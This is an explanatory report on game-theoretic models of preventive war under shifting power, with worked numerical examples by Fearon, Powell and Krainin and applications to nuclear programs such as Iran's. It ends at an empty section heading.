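# Shifting-power bargaining models of preventive war against weapons programs

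## Why states that could bargain sometimes fight

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to bargain or fight from a weaker position later. Shifting-power bargaining models are game-theoretic accounts of how such a war can break out between governments that reason well, know each other's strength and would both be better off at peace. Political scientists have developed them mostly since the 1990s. They are usually applied to nuclear weapons programs, where one government must decide whether to attack before another builds a bomb.

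The models have two players, a rising state and a declining state. Both expect the rising state's military power to grow, for instance because it is about to acquire a nuclear weapon. The declining state's own forces need not shrink. Levy observes in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that a state that is growing can still be in decline if its adversary is growing faster.

### The puzzle and the one-period model

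Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that wars are not fully explained by showing that one side expected to gain, though this is a common way to explain them. War kills people and destroys property, and both governments know this beforehand. They could have agreed at the outset to whatever settlement the fighting would have produced, and avoided the deaths and destruction. An explanation must therefore show what prevented that agreement. Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge the harm a war will do and leaders who leave others to suffer it. He thought both mattered in practice, but wanted to know whether war could occur without either.

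In his illustration, two people are dividing $100. Each can refuse to bargain and instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the same idea a form that suits states, with the cost of war as a share of the thing in dispute. Let the disputed benefits, which might be territory or influence over a region, be worth 1. If the two states fight, the rising state wins everything with probability p and the declining state wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, war destroys a fraction f of the benefits (Powell's own symbol is d). The expected value of war is therefore

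- p(1 − f) for the rising state, and
- (1 − p)(1 − f) for the declining state.

If p = 0.2 and f = 0.2, war is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the rising state and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the declining state. These add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is the bargaining surplus, which the two states save by not fighting. The rising state prefers any peaceful share above 0.16 to war. The declining state prefers peace as long as it keeps more than 0.64, so it will concede up to 0.36. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives the rising state between 0.16 and 0.36 to war, and these divisions form the bargaining range. The width of the range always equals f, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

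The bargaining procedure determines where in the range the two states settle. If the declining state can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers 0.16 and keeps the whole surplus. If the rising state makes the demand, it asks for 0.36.

Fearon subtracts a fixed cost of war from each side, which gives a range from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. With costs of 0.04 and 0.16, this range is the same in this example as when war destroys a share of the prize. The two versions differ once p begins to change, because when war destroys a share of the prize, the side more likely to win bears more of the cost.

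A state's dissatisfaction with what it now has is not enough to cause a war, as Slantchev (2014) shows in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes. Suppose the rising state currently holds 0.10. It would rather fight, since war is worth 0.16 to it. But the declining state holds 0.90 and would lose far less by giving up 0.06 than by fighting. If the rising state held 0.50 instead, the declining state would be the one ready to fight, and the rising state would give ground. Both cannot be dissatisfied at once, because the rising state would have to hold less than 0.16 and more than 0.36. The satisfied state therefore concedes, and the border moves without a war. Even a state that is certain to lose can bargain. With p = 0 and the same f, its rival would still expect only 0.80 from a war and would concede up to 0.20 to avoid one.

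### Three reasons why bargaining may fail

Fearon's result requires only that there is some true probability that each side would win, that neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the stakes finely. Given these assumptions, he found three logically coherent explanations of war.

One reason is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose the rising state has secretly improved its army and knows that its chance of winning is 0.5, while its rival still believes it is 0.2. The rising state will now accept nothing below 0.40, and the declining state will concede nothing above 0.36. Both would do better with a settlement between 0.40 and 0.60 than with war, but the declining state does not know this. It has no reason to believe the rising state's claim to be stronger, because a state whose chance really was 0.2 would make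 the same claim to get a better offer. Secrecy about costs and resolve works in the same way. A government that does not know how much its opponent will tolerate must choose between a modest, safe demand and a larger one that may bring war, and it will often accept some risk.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia was almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of what its untested army could do. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply said it was stronger than they thought, and proving it would have revealed the plan of attack.

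In a commitment problem, by contrast, the two sides may agree entirely about their relative strength and about a deal that both prefer to war. The deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, and no authority stands above states to enforce it. An expected power shift, meaning a change in p over time, creates this problem. The rising state can offer generous terms today but cannot bind itself to keep them once it is stronger. If the coming loss is large enough relative to what peace saves, the declining state does better to fight at once. On Fearon's account, it fights to avoid the worse peace it would otherwise have to accept, and it may do so even if it does not expect an attack.

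States face a similar problem when they bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns believed he would use the advantage to press for more.

Fearon's last explanation is indivisible stakes. If only one prince can sit on a throne, there may be no available outcome inside the bargaining range. Fearon gave this explanation little weight because states can usually add money or other issues to a settlement. Powell denied that it is a separate explanation at all. Suppose the two states in the example draw lots for an indivisible prize, and the rising state has a 0.2 chance of winning. Their expected shares are then 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 0.16 and 0.64 from fighting. Both would do better with the lottery than with war, but the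 loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem. Powell's argument seems logically right, though it does not explain why governments so rarely propose lotteries.

Powell also argued that commitment problems deserved more attention than most formal work had given them. In models where war comes only from private information, learning about the opponent should bring a settlement closer. Yet civil wars go on for years after the two sides have come to know each other well. In the late 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it grew surer of them. Private information may well be present in such cases, but it cannot fully explain them.

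States may also fight because of the cost of keeping the peace, which is not on Fearon's list. The simple model treats peace as free, but Powell and Slantchev both point out that states pay for the forces that protect a settlement. If those forces cost the two states in the example more than 0.20 in total, and a war would end the need for them, the surplus is gone and no division leaves both states better off than fighting.

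### Preventive war and preemptive attack

"Preventive" and "preemptive" describe responses to different problems, although governments and newspapers often use the words interchangeably. In *Preventive War*, Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. A preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes to be imminent, and aims to gain the advantage of striking first. A state that preempts would usually rather avoid war, while a state that acts preventively wants war soon because it fears fighting later on worse terms. The distinction does not depend on scale, and Levy's earlier article gives a raid as an example of each: Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, and its attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive.

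The one-period model can represent preemption without any change over time. Suppose the rising state would win with probability 0.35 if it struck first but only 0.05 if its rival did. It now needs a share of at least 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 to hold back. The declining state would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first, so it expects 0.76 from attacking and will leave its rival no more than 0.24. No division therefore gives both states a reason to wait. Both would still prefer many divisions to the war they would actually get, but neither could trust the other to keep to one. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. He did not find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, and thought it more likely that such advantages shrink the bargaining range and so aggravate other causes of war.

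Some scholars use "preventive" for action against any grave future threat, including a loss of prestige or a breakdown of international order. Levy limits the term to action against shifts in military power because he thinks a broader definition makes causes harder to tell apart. He also warns that the phrase "preventive war" mixes a motive with an outcome. He knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause, and he prefers to treat it as one cause among several.

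### Why nuclear programs became the standard case

Most power shifts are slow because economies and populations grow over decades, so a declining state has time to find allies or rearm. Levy argues that a limited shift is most likely to provoke force when it takes the rising state across a threshold of military power, and that the nuclear threshold is the clearest one. A first bomb may change what a state can demand far more than another armoured division would, and may do so almost overnight. Before the bomb is finished, a rival can still attack the program's reactors, enrichment plants and laboratories, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Measures that stop or reverse another state's weapons program, including force, are called counterproliferation.

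Still, states do not usually respond with an attack. The United States did not use force to keep the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb. According to Levy, a government considering a strike has to weigh how the target would respond, whether the strike would do enough damage, and how quickly the target could rebuild. If rebuilding takes only a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk.

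The usual measure of how much of that period remains is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) for one bomb after deciding to do so. For uranium, breakout time depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) the state has and how enriched its stock already is. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, estimates that a site with 3,132 centrifuges could make the fuel for five weapons in about 15 days from uranium enriched to 60%, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5%, or 496 days from natural uranium.

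The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a former American official said one year was chosen because it allowed enough time to organise an international response. By May 2025, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had expanded its enrichment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that breakout time was probably less than a week.

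That fall does not mean a bomb was a week away, because a state must also turn the material into a working device, a step known as weaponization. American officials estimated in 2015, and again in 2022, that weaponization would take Iran about a year. A state can produce the material and work on the device at the same time, so the date of the first weapon depends on whichever takes longer. The Congressional Research Service adds that breakout estimates assume the use of declared plants, although American officials long thought a covert route more likely. Models of hidden programs start from the possibility of a covert route.

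This gap between having fuel and having a weapon also affects how to classify the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* puts Iran's breakout time before the strikes at close to zero but finds no evidence that weaponization was imminent. If that is correct, the attack on the nuclear program was preventive in Levy's sense, despite the short breakout time.

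It is uncertain how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) gives American estimates that Iran needed three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. It describes these as times to produce fissile material, but the earlier estimate is so far from the Defense Intelligence Agency's that it probably includes building the weapon. Inspectors cannot resolve the uncertainty either. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that in November 2026, with a further war under way since February, the International Atomic Energy Agency still had no access to the bombed sites. The agency could not account for roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and did not know the exact location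 of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan.

### How the models weigh the future

A state that attacks preventively accepts a sure loss now to avoid losses later, perhaps much later. To compare them, the models use a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a benefit of 1 received one period later. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives in two periods. A benefit of 1 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. If war settles the dispute for good and permanently destroys a fraction f of each period's benefits, the value of war to each side is also multiplied by 10, so the 0.16 and 0.64 in the example become 1.6 and 6.4.

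A higher δ means a more patient government, but δ also depends on the length of a period. A δ of 0.9 for a year corresponds to about 0.99 for a month. The value real leaders use is hard to know. Levy suggests that elected leaders may discount the future heavily, because they answer for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would make leaders give more weight to a coming decline.

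## How an expected shift in power leads to preventive war

In the one-period model, the two states can always find a deal. When they share benefits in every period, they can still divide today's however they like, but any agreement about later periods is only a promise. Earlier accounts of preventive war observed only that a declining state may do better to fight now than to face an attack later. Fearon objected that these accounts ignored the rising state. It is still weak and does not want a war, so it has good reason to offer enough concessions, now and in the future, to make attacking it not worthwhile. His model shows why it may be unable to offer enough.

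### The model step by step

The states divide benefits worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. In every period, the rising state demands a share x, and the declining state either accepts the rest or goes to war. War can happen only once, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by a fixed amount c. The rising state would win with probability p<sub>1</sub> in the first period and with a higher probability p<sub>2</sub> in any later period. Both states know all of this.

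The way to solve the game is to start with the later periods and work back.

1. From the second period on, nothing changes any more. Accepting a demand of x in every period is worth (1 − x)/(1 − δ) to the declining state, and war is worth (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state raises its demand until these are equal, which gives x<sub>2</sub> = p<sub>2</sub> + c(1 − δ).
2. In the first period, the most the rising state can do for its rival is to demand nothing. The declining state then has 1 today and 1 − x<sub>2</sub> in every later period, so peace is worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ).
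3. War in the first period is worth (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state.
4. The declining state attacks if war is worth more than the best available peace. Putting in the value of x<sub>2</sub> and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives the condition

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)².

The left side is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted by one period. The declining state attacks if this increase is too large relative to its cost of war.

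If δ = 0.95, a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total. If c = 2, a tenth of that total, and p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, war today is worth 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 to the declining state. If p<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, the rising state will demand 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4 from the second period on and leave the declining state 0.6. Even if the declining state gets everything today, peace is worth only 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 20 = 12.4 to it, so it attacks. With these values of δ, c and p<sub>1</sub>, the right side of the condition is only 0.005, and the declining state attacks whenever p<sub>2</sub> is above about 0.22.

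War still leaves both states worse off than a binding agreement would. Suppose it would also cost the rising state 2, so that fighting today is worth 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 2 to it. If the rising state could commit to taking 0.2 in every period, it would get 4 and its rival 16, each 2 more than from war. But from the second period on, it can take 0.4 without a fight. Both governments can foresee this, so a promise to take only 0.2 is not credible.

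### Fear of a worse peace

In this model, if the declining state does not fight in the first period, the rising state makes a larger demand, the declining state accepts it, and there is peace from then on. Fearon therefore argued that the declining state fights to avoid a worse peace, not a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain with the United States from a much stronger position. On Fearon's reading, the war was meant to prevent this.

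In the model, each government fully understands the other's motives and knows that the other would like to avoid the losses of war. The declining state mistrusts its rival even if it does not think the rival aggressive, because any government in the rising state's position would ask for more once it could get more.

The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accept a larger demand, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack in the first period. In the example, however, both states know that in the second period the declining state will prefer to accept any demand below 0.4.

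Fearon thought preventive motives were more common than preemptive ones. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In Fearon's own reading of July 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, because a war would still have damaged it. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders feared that its support for the Slavs there would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within.

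In principle, Russia could have promised not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, and Germany and Austria would then have had no reason to attack. Fearon thought such a deal so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. It would have been hard to monitor, and once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat bolder Russian policy whatever the two had agreed.

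The case is a weaker example of a war caused by the preventive motive alone. The German government accepted a serious risk that Russia would fight for Serbia, but at the start of the crisis it seems to have hoped that Russia would not oppose Austria's demands on Serbia. A government set on preventive war would hardly have hoped for that. Fearon concluded that the fear of Russian growth made Berlin more willing to run risks, and that other causes, such as private information, probably also contributed to the war. This fits Levy's view that the preventive motive is one cause among several.

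### When the shift is larger than the surplus

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In each, two parties divide benefits every period and cannot commit to future divisions. Either can use force to secure a share permanently, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the share each could secure changes over time.

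His general condition, which Powell applied to war in 2006, needs three quantities. Let B be the total present value of the benefits, 1/(1 − δ). Let M<sub>R</sub>(t) be the payoff the rising state can guarantee itself by fighting in period t, and M<sub>D</sub>(t) the payoff the declining state can guarantee itself in the same way. To prevent an attack, the rising state can hand over everything today. For the future it can credibly promise only what is left after its own guaranteed payoff, because it would never settle for less than it could get by fighting. Its best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + δ[B − M<sub>R</sub>(t+1)]. If M<sub>D</sub>(t) is larger than this, the declining state fights. Rearranging the terms gives

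δM<sub>R</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>R</sub>(t) > B − [M<sub>R</sub>(t) + M<sub>D</sub>(t)].

War follows when the shift in power over a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is measured by the increase in what the rising state can guarantee itself.

In Powell's territorial model, war destroys a fraction f of the benefits, and it is the declining state that makes an offer in each period. After the shift it has to offer p<sub>2</sub>(1 − f), which is just enough to keep the rising state from fighting. Following the same steps as before, the declining state attacks if

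δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > f/(1 − f).

Powell himself states the result for very patient states, where δ is close to 1 and drops out.

With p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, fighting today is worth 3.2 to the rising state and 12.8 to the declining state. The remaining 4 out of 20 is the surplus. If p<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, the rising state will be able to guarantee itself 9.6 in the next period, which is worth 9.12 today. That is 5.92 more than it can guarantee itself now, so the shift is larger than the surplus. The declining state can get at most 10.88 from peace, which is less than the 12.8 it gets from fighting, so it attacks.

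If p<sub>2</sub> = 0.4, the shift is only 2.88 and there is no war. The declining state keeps everything today and makes concessions once its rival is stronger, for a total payoff of 13.92. The rising state accepts getting nothing today because waiting is worth 6.08 to it and fighting only 3.2. War occurs only if p<sub>2</sub> exceeds about 0.47.

### Why it matters who makes the offers

The thresholds in the two examples, 0.47 and 0.22, are very different, although war destroys 4 in both. In one example each state loses 2, and in the other war destroys a fifth of 20. The games differ in how they count the cost of war and in which state makes the proposals. Changing one feature at a time shows which matters. The table gives the value of p<sub>2</sub> above which the declining state attacks, with p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and δ = 0.95.

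| Cost of war | Rising state makes the demands | Declining state makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed cost of 2 to each state | 0.22 (Fearon's game) | 0.42 |
| A fifth of all benefits | 0.22 | 0.47 (Powell's game) |

Nearly all of the difference comes from which state makes the proposals, because that state keeps the surplus. The declining state cares about who will keep it after the shift. When f = 0.2, the declining state attacks if it expects the rising state to take more than about 0.38 in each later period. If the declining state will be making the offers, the rising state will get only 0.8p<sub>2</sub>, which exceeds that limit when p<sub>2</sub> is above 0.47. If the rising state will be making the demands, it will get a further 0.2, so a p<sub>2</sub> of 0.22 is enough. If the two split the surplus evenly, the threshold for p<sub>2</sub> is about 0.35.

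This also explains why the right side of Fearon's condition is so small. When the rising state takes the whole surplus, later peace is worth no more to the declining state than later war. Waiting is then worth the same to the declining state as taking everything today and fighting in the next period. Compared with fighting now, it saves only the interest on postponing the cost of war by one period. As δ approaches 1, that saving disappears, and almost any one-step rise in p is enough to cause a war.

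Powell's general condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. Powell proved that if it holds at some point along every efficient path, meaning every course of events without fighting, the game has no peaceful equilibrium, whichever side makes the offers. War can also occur when the condition fails. In the game with fixed costs, the condition holds only when p<sub>2</sub> is above 0.42, but Fearon's states fight at 0.3 because the rising state cannot promise to leave its rival any of the surplus.

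In real negotiations neither government makes all the proposals, so the two thresholds are better read as the ends of a range than as rival estimates. Fearon describes his rising state's demands as attempts at a fait accompli, in which the state makes a change first and its rival must then accept it or fight. This seems to fit a state that can move troops into disputed land under the protection of a new weapon. Powell's version suits a dispute in which the declining state holds the territory and decides how much to give up.

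### Preemption and strategic territory

Fearon treated preventive war, preemptive attack and conflict over strategic territory as separate kinds of commitment problem. Powell argued that all three come from a large, rapid shift in power.

In a preemptive attack, the shift in power comes from the decision to wait, even if no economy or arsenal grows. A state that keeps bargaining leaves the advantage of striking first to its opponent. In the earlier example of preemption, the rising state would win with probability 0.35 if it struck first and 0.05 if its rival did. If the rival decides not to attack, the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.05 to 0.35 in one step. Putting these numbers into Powell's territorial condition with δ = 0.95 gives 0.95 × 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.28, which is above f/(1 − f) = 0.25, so there is war.

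When states bargain over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, the concession itself causes the shift in power, as Finland feared in 1939. Fearon found that this can lead to war only under restrictive conditions. In his model of this case, which Powell restates, there is no war as long as small transfers of land make only small differences to the chance of winning. One state keeps demanding a little more, and each demand leaves the other just willing to give way. War can occur only if a small transfer changes the chance of winning abruptly, for instance because it includes a mountain pass or a river crossing.

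The required size of the jump again depends on who makes the proposals. If the state that is gaining land makes the demands and both states are very patient, a jump of any size is enough. If the state that is losing land makes the offers and war destroys a fraction f of the benefits, the jump must be at least f/(1 − f), or 0.25 when f = 0.2. Powell considered a jump of that size much less plausible. A small pass or ridge would not produce one unless control of it decided the war.

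Powell also found a related problem inside a single state. Suppose the faction in power must share the country's wealth with a rival faction, and winning a war would make it more likely to stay in power. It may then reject a settlement that would leave the country as a whole better off. The rival would gain from the settlement and would like to promise compensation, but once in power it would have no reason to pay. If each state acted as a single decision-maker, the two would not fight.

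### How much depends on the assumptions

The rising state breaks its promise because nobody can enforce it. In Fearon's example with p<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, an outside power that could hold the rising state to a share between 0.1 and 0.3 in every period would leave both states better off than war, without having to stop the rising state from growing stronger. States might also avoid war without an enforcer if they could transfer sources of power to each other. Fearon interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

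The models also limit what the rising state can concede today. In the same example, the declining state needs 2.6 in the first period to make up for its later losses, but only 1 is available. Slantchev uses a two-period game without discounting to show that this limit is essential. The rising state's chance of winning goes from 1/4 to 2/3. To avoid a war in the first period, it would give up as much as 7/6 of that period's benefits, and the declining state would accept as little as 7/6 minus the two sides' combined costs of war. Some concession would therefore always suit both, but if the combined costs are below 1/6, any such concession exceeds the period's total benefits, and they fight.

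Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this limit to a shortage of ready money. When the benefits in his model vary from period to period, war is more likely in periods when they are small, because the rising state has less to offer. Anything that lets it pay more at once, such as credit or foreign aid, makes peace easier. But a lender needs some way to make the rising state repay, or the same commitment problem arises with the loan.

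In a model that Powell describes, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the same limit to explain coups. A poor majority is in power during a slump, when the rich could profitably seize the state. The majority cannot cut taxes on the rich below zero, so to buy them off it has to promise several years of low taxes. But once the economy recovers, a coup is no longer profitable and the majority can raise taxes again. The rich expect this, so they seize power during the slump.

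Both Fearon and Powell assume that war settles the dispute for good. This makes war more attractive, because the declining state suffers the damage once and, if it wins, never faces the problem again. The assumption fits the conquest of a country better than the bombing of a weapons program, which the target may rebuild. But a temporary result can also justify war if it lasts long enough. In Powell's game with p<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, suppose that the states return to bargaining at that level after some number of periods, whoever won. If the damage from the war is over by then, the declining state prefers war as long as the result lasts at least five periods. If the damage is permanent, the result must last at least 17. In either case, an attack that gains only two or three periods would not be worth a full war.

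The last assumption is that both sides know how large the shift will be. Fearon's states have no private information in this model, and they fight partly because they agree about how power will change. A declining state that did not expect the shift would accept today's terms. In practice, governments have to guess. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub model states that estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. They found that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than models that ignore this uncertainty predict.

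Doubt about whether power will shift can prevent a war, but it does not always do so. Suppose that in Powell's game p<sub>2</sub> is equally likely to rise to 0.6 or stay at 0.2. The declining state would attack if it were sure of 0.6, but the average is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.47, so it waits. If the two possibilities were 0.9 and 0.2, the average would be 0.55 and the declining state would attack, even though half the time power would not have shifted.

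Powell wrote that his own condition, a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus, may seem implausible, and that the models are too general for anyone to say what values would be realistic. States choose how much to spend on arms, so a state that sees its rival growing can rearm and offset at least part of the change. To meet the condition in the example, the rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by 0.27 in one period, even after its rival had rearmed. Ordinary economic growth is unlikely to cause such a large shift, but a first nuclear weapon might, because more tanks and aircraft would do little to offset it.

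## What changes when the shift is postponed, slowed or made smaller

A government that fears a large power shift can often sabotage a weapons program, restrict its supplies or bomb part of it without going to war. Officials usually describe the result as a number of months or years gained. In the models, that number can mean four different things.

- The date of the shift moves from one known date to a later one, for instance because a strike destroys a plant that takes two years to rebuild.
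- The rising state gains the same amount of power in the end, but over more periods, for instance because a shortage of parts lets it build only a few weapons a year.
- The rising state ends up with a lower chance of winning a war than it would otherwise have had, for instance because its rival has built better defences.
- The date is unknown, and the program becomes less likely to succeed in any given period, for instance because faulty components make more of its tests fail.

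Postponing a shift in power, slowing it and making it smaller affect the risk of war in different ways, though people call all three "delay". Powell's condition compares each period only with the next, so it must be extended to later periods to show the differences. Powell does not state the condition in the form derived below, and the arithmetic is this report's.

### A condition for many periods

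Let p(t) be the rising state's chance of winning a war in period t. As before, the benefits are worth 1 in each period and war permanently destroys a fraction f of them. Peace can last only if the declining state never does better by fighting. We can test this by comparing any period t with period t + k.

1. In period t + k, the rising state could get p(t + k)(1 − f)/(1 − δ) by fighting. A lasting peace must give it at least that much from then on.
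2. In period t, that amount is worth δ<sup>k</sup>p(t + k)(1 − f)/(1 − δ). Even if the rising state takes nothing in the meantime, the declining state can get no more than the rest of the total, which is [1 − δ<sup>k</sup>p(t + k)(1 − f)]/(1 − δ).
3. War in period t gives the declining state [1 − p(t)](1 − f)/(1 − δ).
4. Peace must be worth at least as much as war. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ, dividing by 1 − f and rearranging gives

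δ<sup>k</sup>p(t + k) − p(t) ≤ f/(1 − f), for every period t and every k.

When k = 1, this is Powell's test. With larger k, it also covers increases that are small in each period but large in total. If the condition fails for any pair of dates, there will be a war at some point, whichever state makes the offers. A peaceful equilibrium exists if the condition holds for every pair, p never falls, and the declining state makes the offers.

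In the examples below, the rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.2 to 0.6. I use δ = 0.95 and f = 0.2, so the limit f/(1 − f) is 0.25. The declining state makes the offers unless noted otherwise.

### Moving a known date

If the whole shift happens on one known date, the left side of the condition in the period just before it is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.37, which is above the limit. This value is the same whether the date is next year or in twenty years. In this model, postponing the shift therefore delays the war until the last period before the new date rather than preventing it.

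The declining state attacks in the last period before the shift and has no reason to fight earlier. By waiting a period while its rival's strength is constant, it avoids a period of war damage, worth 0.2, and loses no power. In each period of waiting, it offers the rising state 0.16, just enough to keep it from fighting, and keeps 0.84.

Delay can still be worthwhile for a government that expects to fight in the end. A war today destroys benefits worth 4, while a war ten periods from now destroys benefits with a present value of about 2.4, so postponing the shift by ten periods is worth up to 1.6 to the declining state. The chance of a change of government, a new alliance or a similar event in the meantime may be the best reason to postpone a shift, but the model leaves such events out.

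When the shift is far away, both states could do better with a lasting peace than with a war. Suppose the shift is twenty periods away. The rising state would accept nothing until then in return for lasting peace, because its later share of 0.48 per period is worth 3.44 today, while fighting now is worth 3.2. The declining state would get 16.6 from this deal, compared with 15.3 if it shares the benefits for nineteen periods and then attacks. But just before the shift, the declining state would already have enjoyed nearly twenty periods of benefits, and from then on keeping the deal would be worth only 10.88 to it, compared with 12.8 for attacking. Its promise not to attack is therefore not credible, so the rising state will not give up its share.

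### Spreading the same gain over more periods

In a 1999 model that Powell summarises in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, the rising state's chance of winning increases in equal steps over a fixed number of periods. He showed that patient states will fight if each step is larger than the share of the benefits that war consumes. He also suggested that differences in economic growth are too small to cause war in this way.

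But small steps can add up to a shift that rules out peace. The table applies both tests to the increase from 0.2 to 0.6. The middle column gives the largest value for any single step, and the last column gives the value for the whole shift, measured from the first period. Peace requires both values to be at most 0.25.

| Number of equal steps | One period ahead | Whole shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
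| 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The one-period test detects a problem only when the shift happens in a single step. The longer condition rules out lasting peace when the shift takes five steps or fewer. With five steps, the best possible peace is worth 12.57 to the declining state, less than the 12.8 it gets from war in the first period. With six, the states can avoid war because the declining state can keep everything for six periods and give up 0.48 in each period after that, which is worth 12.94 to it.

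In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) modeled shifts that could take any number of periods, between two states with complete information, so that each knew how power would change. He proved that war is certain under a condition that covers more cases than earlier work had identified. The condition implies that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that a shift may cause war only after some time.

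Krainin's result is consistent with Powell's theorem, because Powell's condition is not necessary for war. But it weakens the inference that, because each year's change is small, slow economic growth cannot cause a war. Krainin presents the result as a link between bargaining models and the older power transition theory, which explains major wars by the long-term rise of a challenger.

The one-period test also depends on the length of a period, which the modeller chooses. Suppose the shift from 0.2 to 0.6 takes two years and δ is 0.95 per year. If each period is a year, the shift has two steps and passes the test, with a highest value of 0.18. If each period is two years, δ is about 0.90 per period, the shift is a single jump, and the value is 0.34. The longer condition gives 0.34 in both cases because it compares the start of the shift with its end.

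Krainin's finding about late wars is easiest to see when power grows slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is 0.20 in the first period, then 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, and then jumps to 0.60. The long-run condition already fails in the first period, with a value of 0.29. Yet the declining state does not attack until the fourth, because by waiting in each earlier period it loses at most about 0.14 from its declining power and avoids 0.20 in war damage. An observer might conclude from the first three periods that the declining state had accepted its rival's rise.

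How much a shift must slow down to avoid preventive war depends on how patient the declining state is. Three equal steps are enough with δ = 0.9, but it takes six with δ = 0.95, fifteen with δ = 0.98 and 29 with δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, slowing the shift stops helping and only its total size matters. This is because a slower shift delays what the rising state can eventually demand without reducing it, and a patient government gives future demands nearly as much weight as present ones.

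If Levy is right that elected leaders discount the future heavily, slow shifts should rarely lead them to attack. Forecasts of military power fifteen years ahead are also unlikely to be accurate. Krainin's result is therefore better evidence that slow shifts can cause war in principle than that they often do.

### Making the gain smaller

A smaller gain reduces the rising state's later demands. In the example, there is no war if its final chance of winning is 0.47 or less, the limit worked out earlier for a single jump. The limit falls only slightly, to 0.45, for very patient governments.

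To prevent war, the increase has to shrink by about a third, from 0.40 to 0.27. A smaller reduction may not be enough. If the declining state's defences lower the final figure only to 0.5, the value in the period before the jump is 0.275, which is still above the limit, and war still occurs. But a reduction of that size can prevent war if the increase is also slower. If the increase to 0.5 takes place in three equal steps, every value is below the limit.

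A temporary gain can also cause a war, because the condition applies to every later date, including a brief peak. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will be 0.6 for one period and then return to 0.2. The declining state still faces a value of 0.37 just before the increase. If it waited, its rival would have a reason to attack at the peak, because the advantage would be about to disappear. Ensuring that a new weapon gives only a brief advantage therefore does not make the advantage small.

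### Lowering the chance of success in each period

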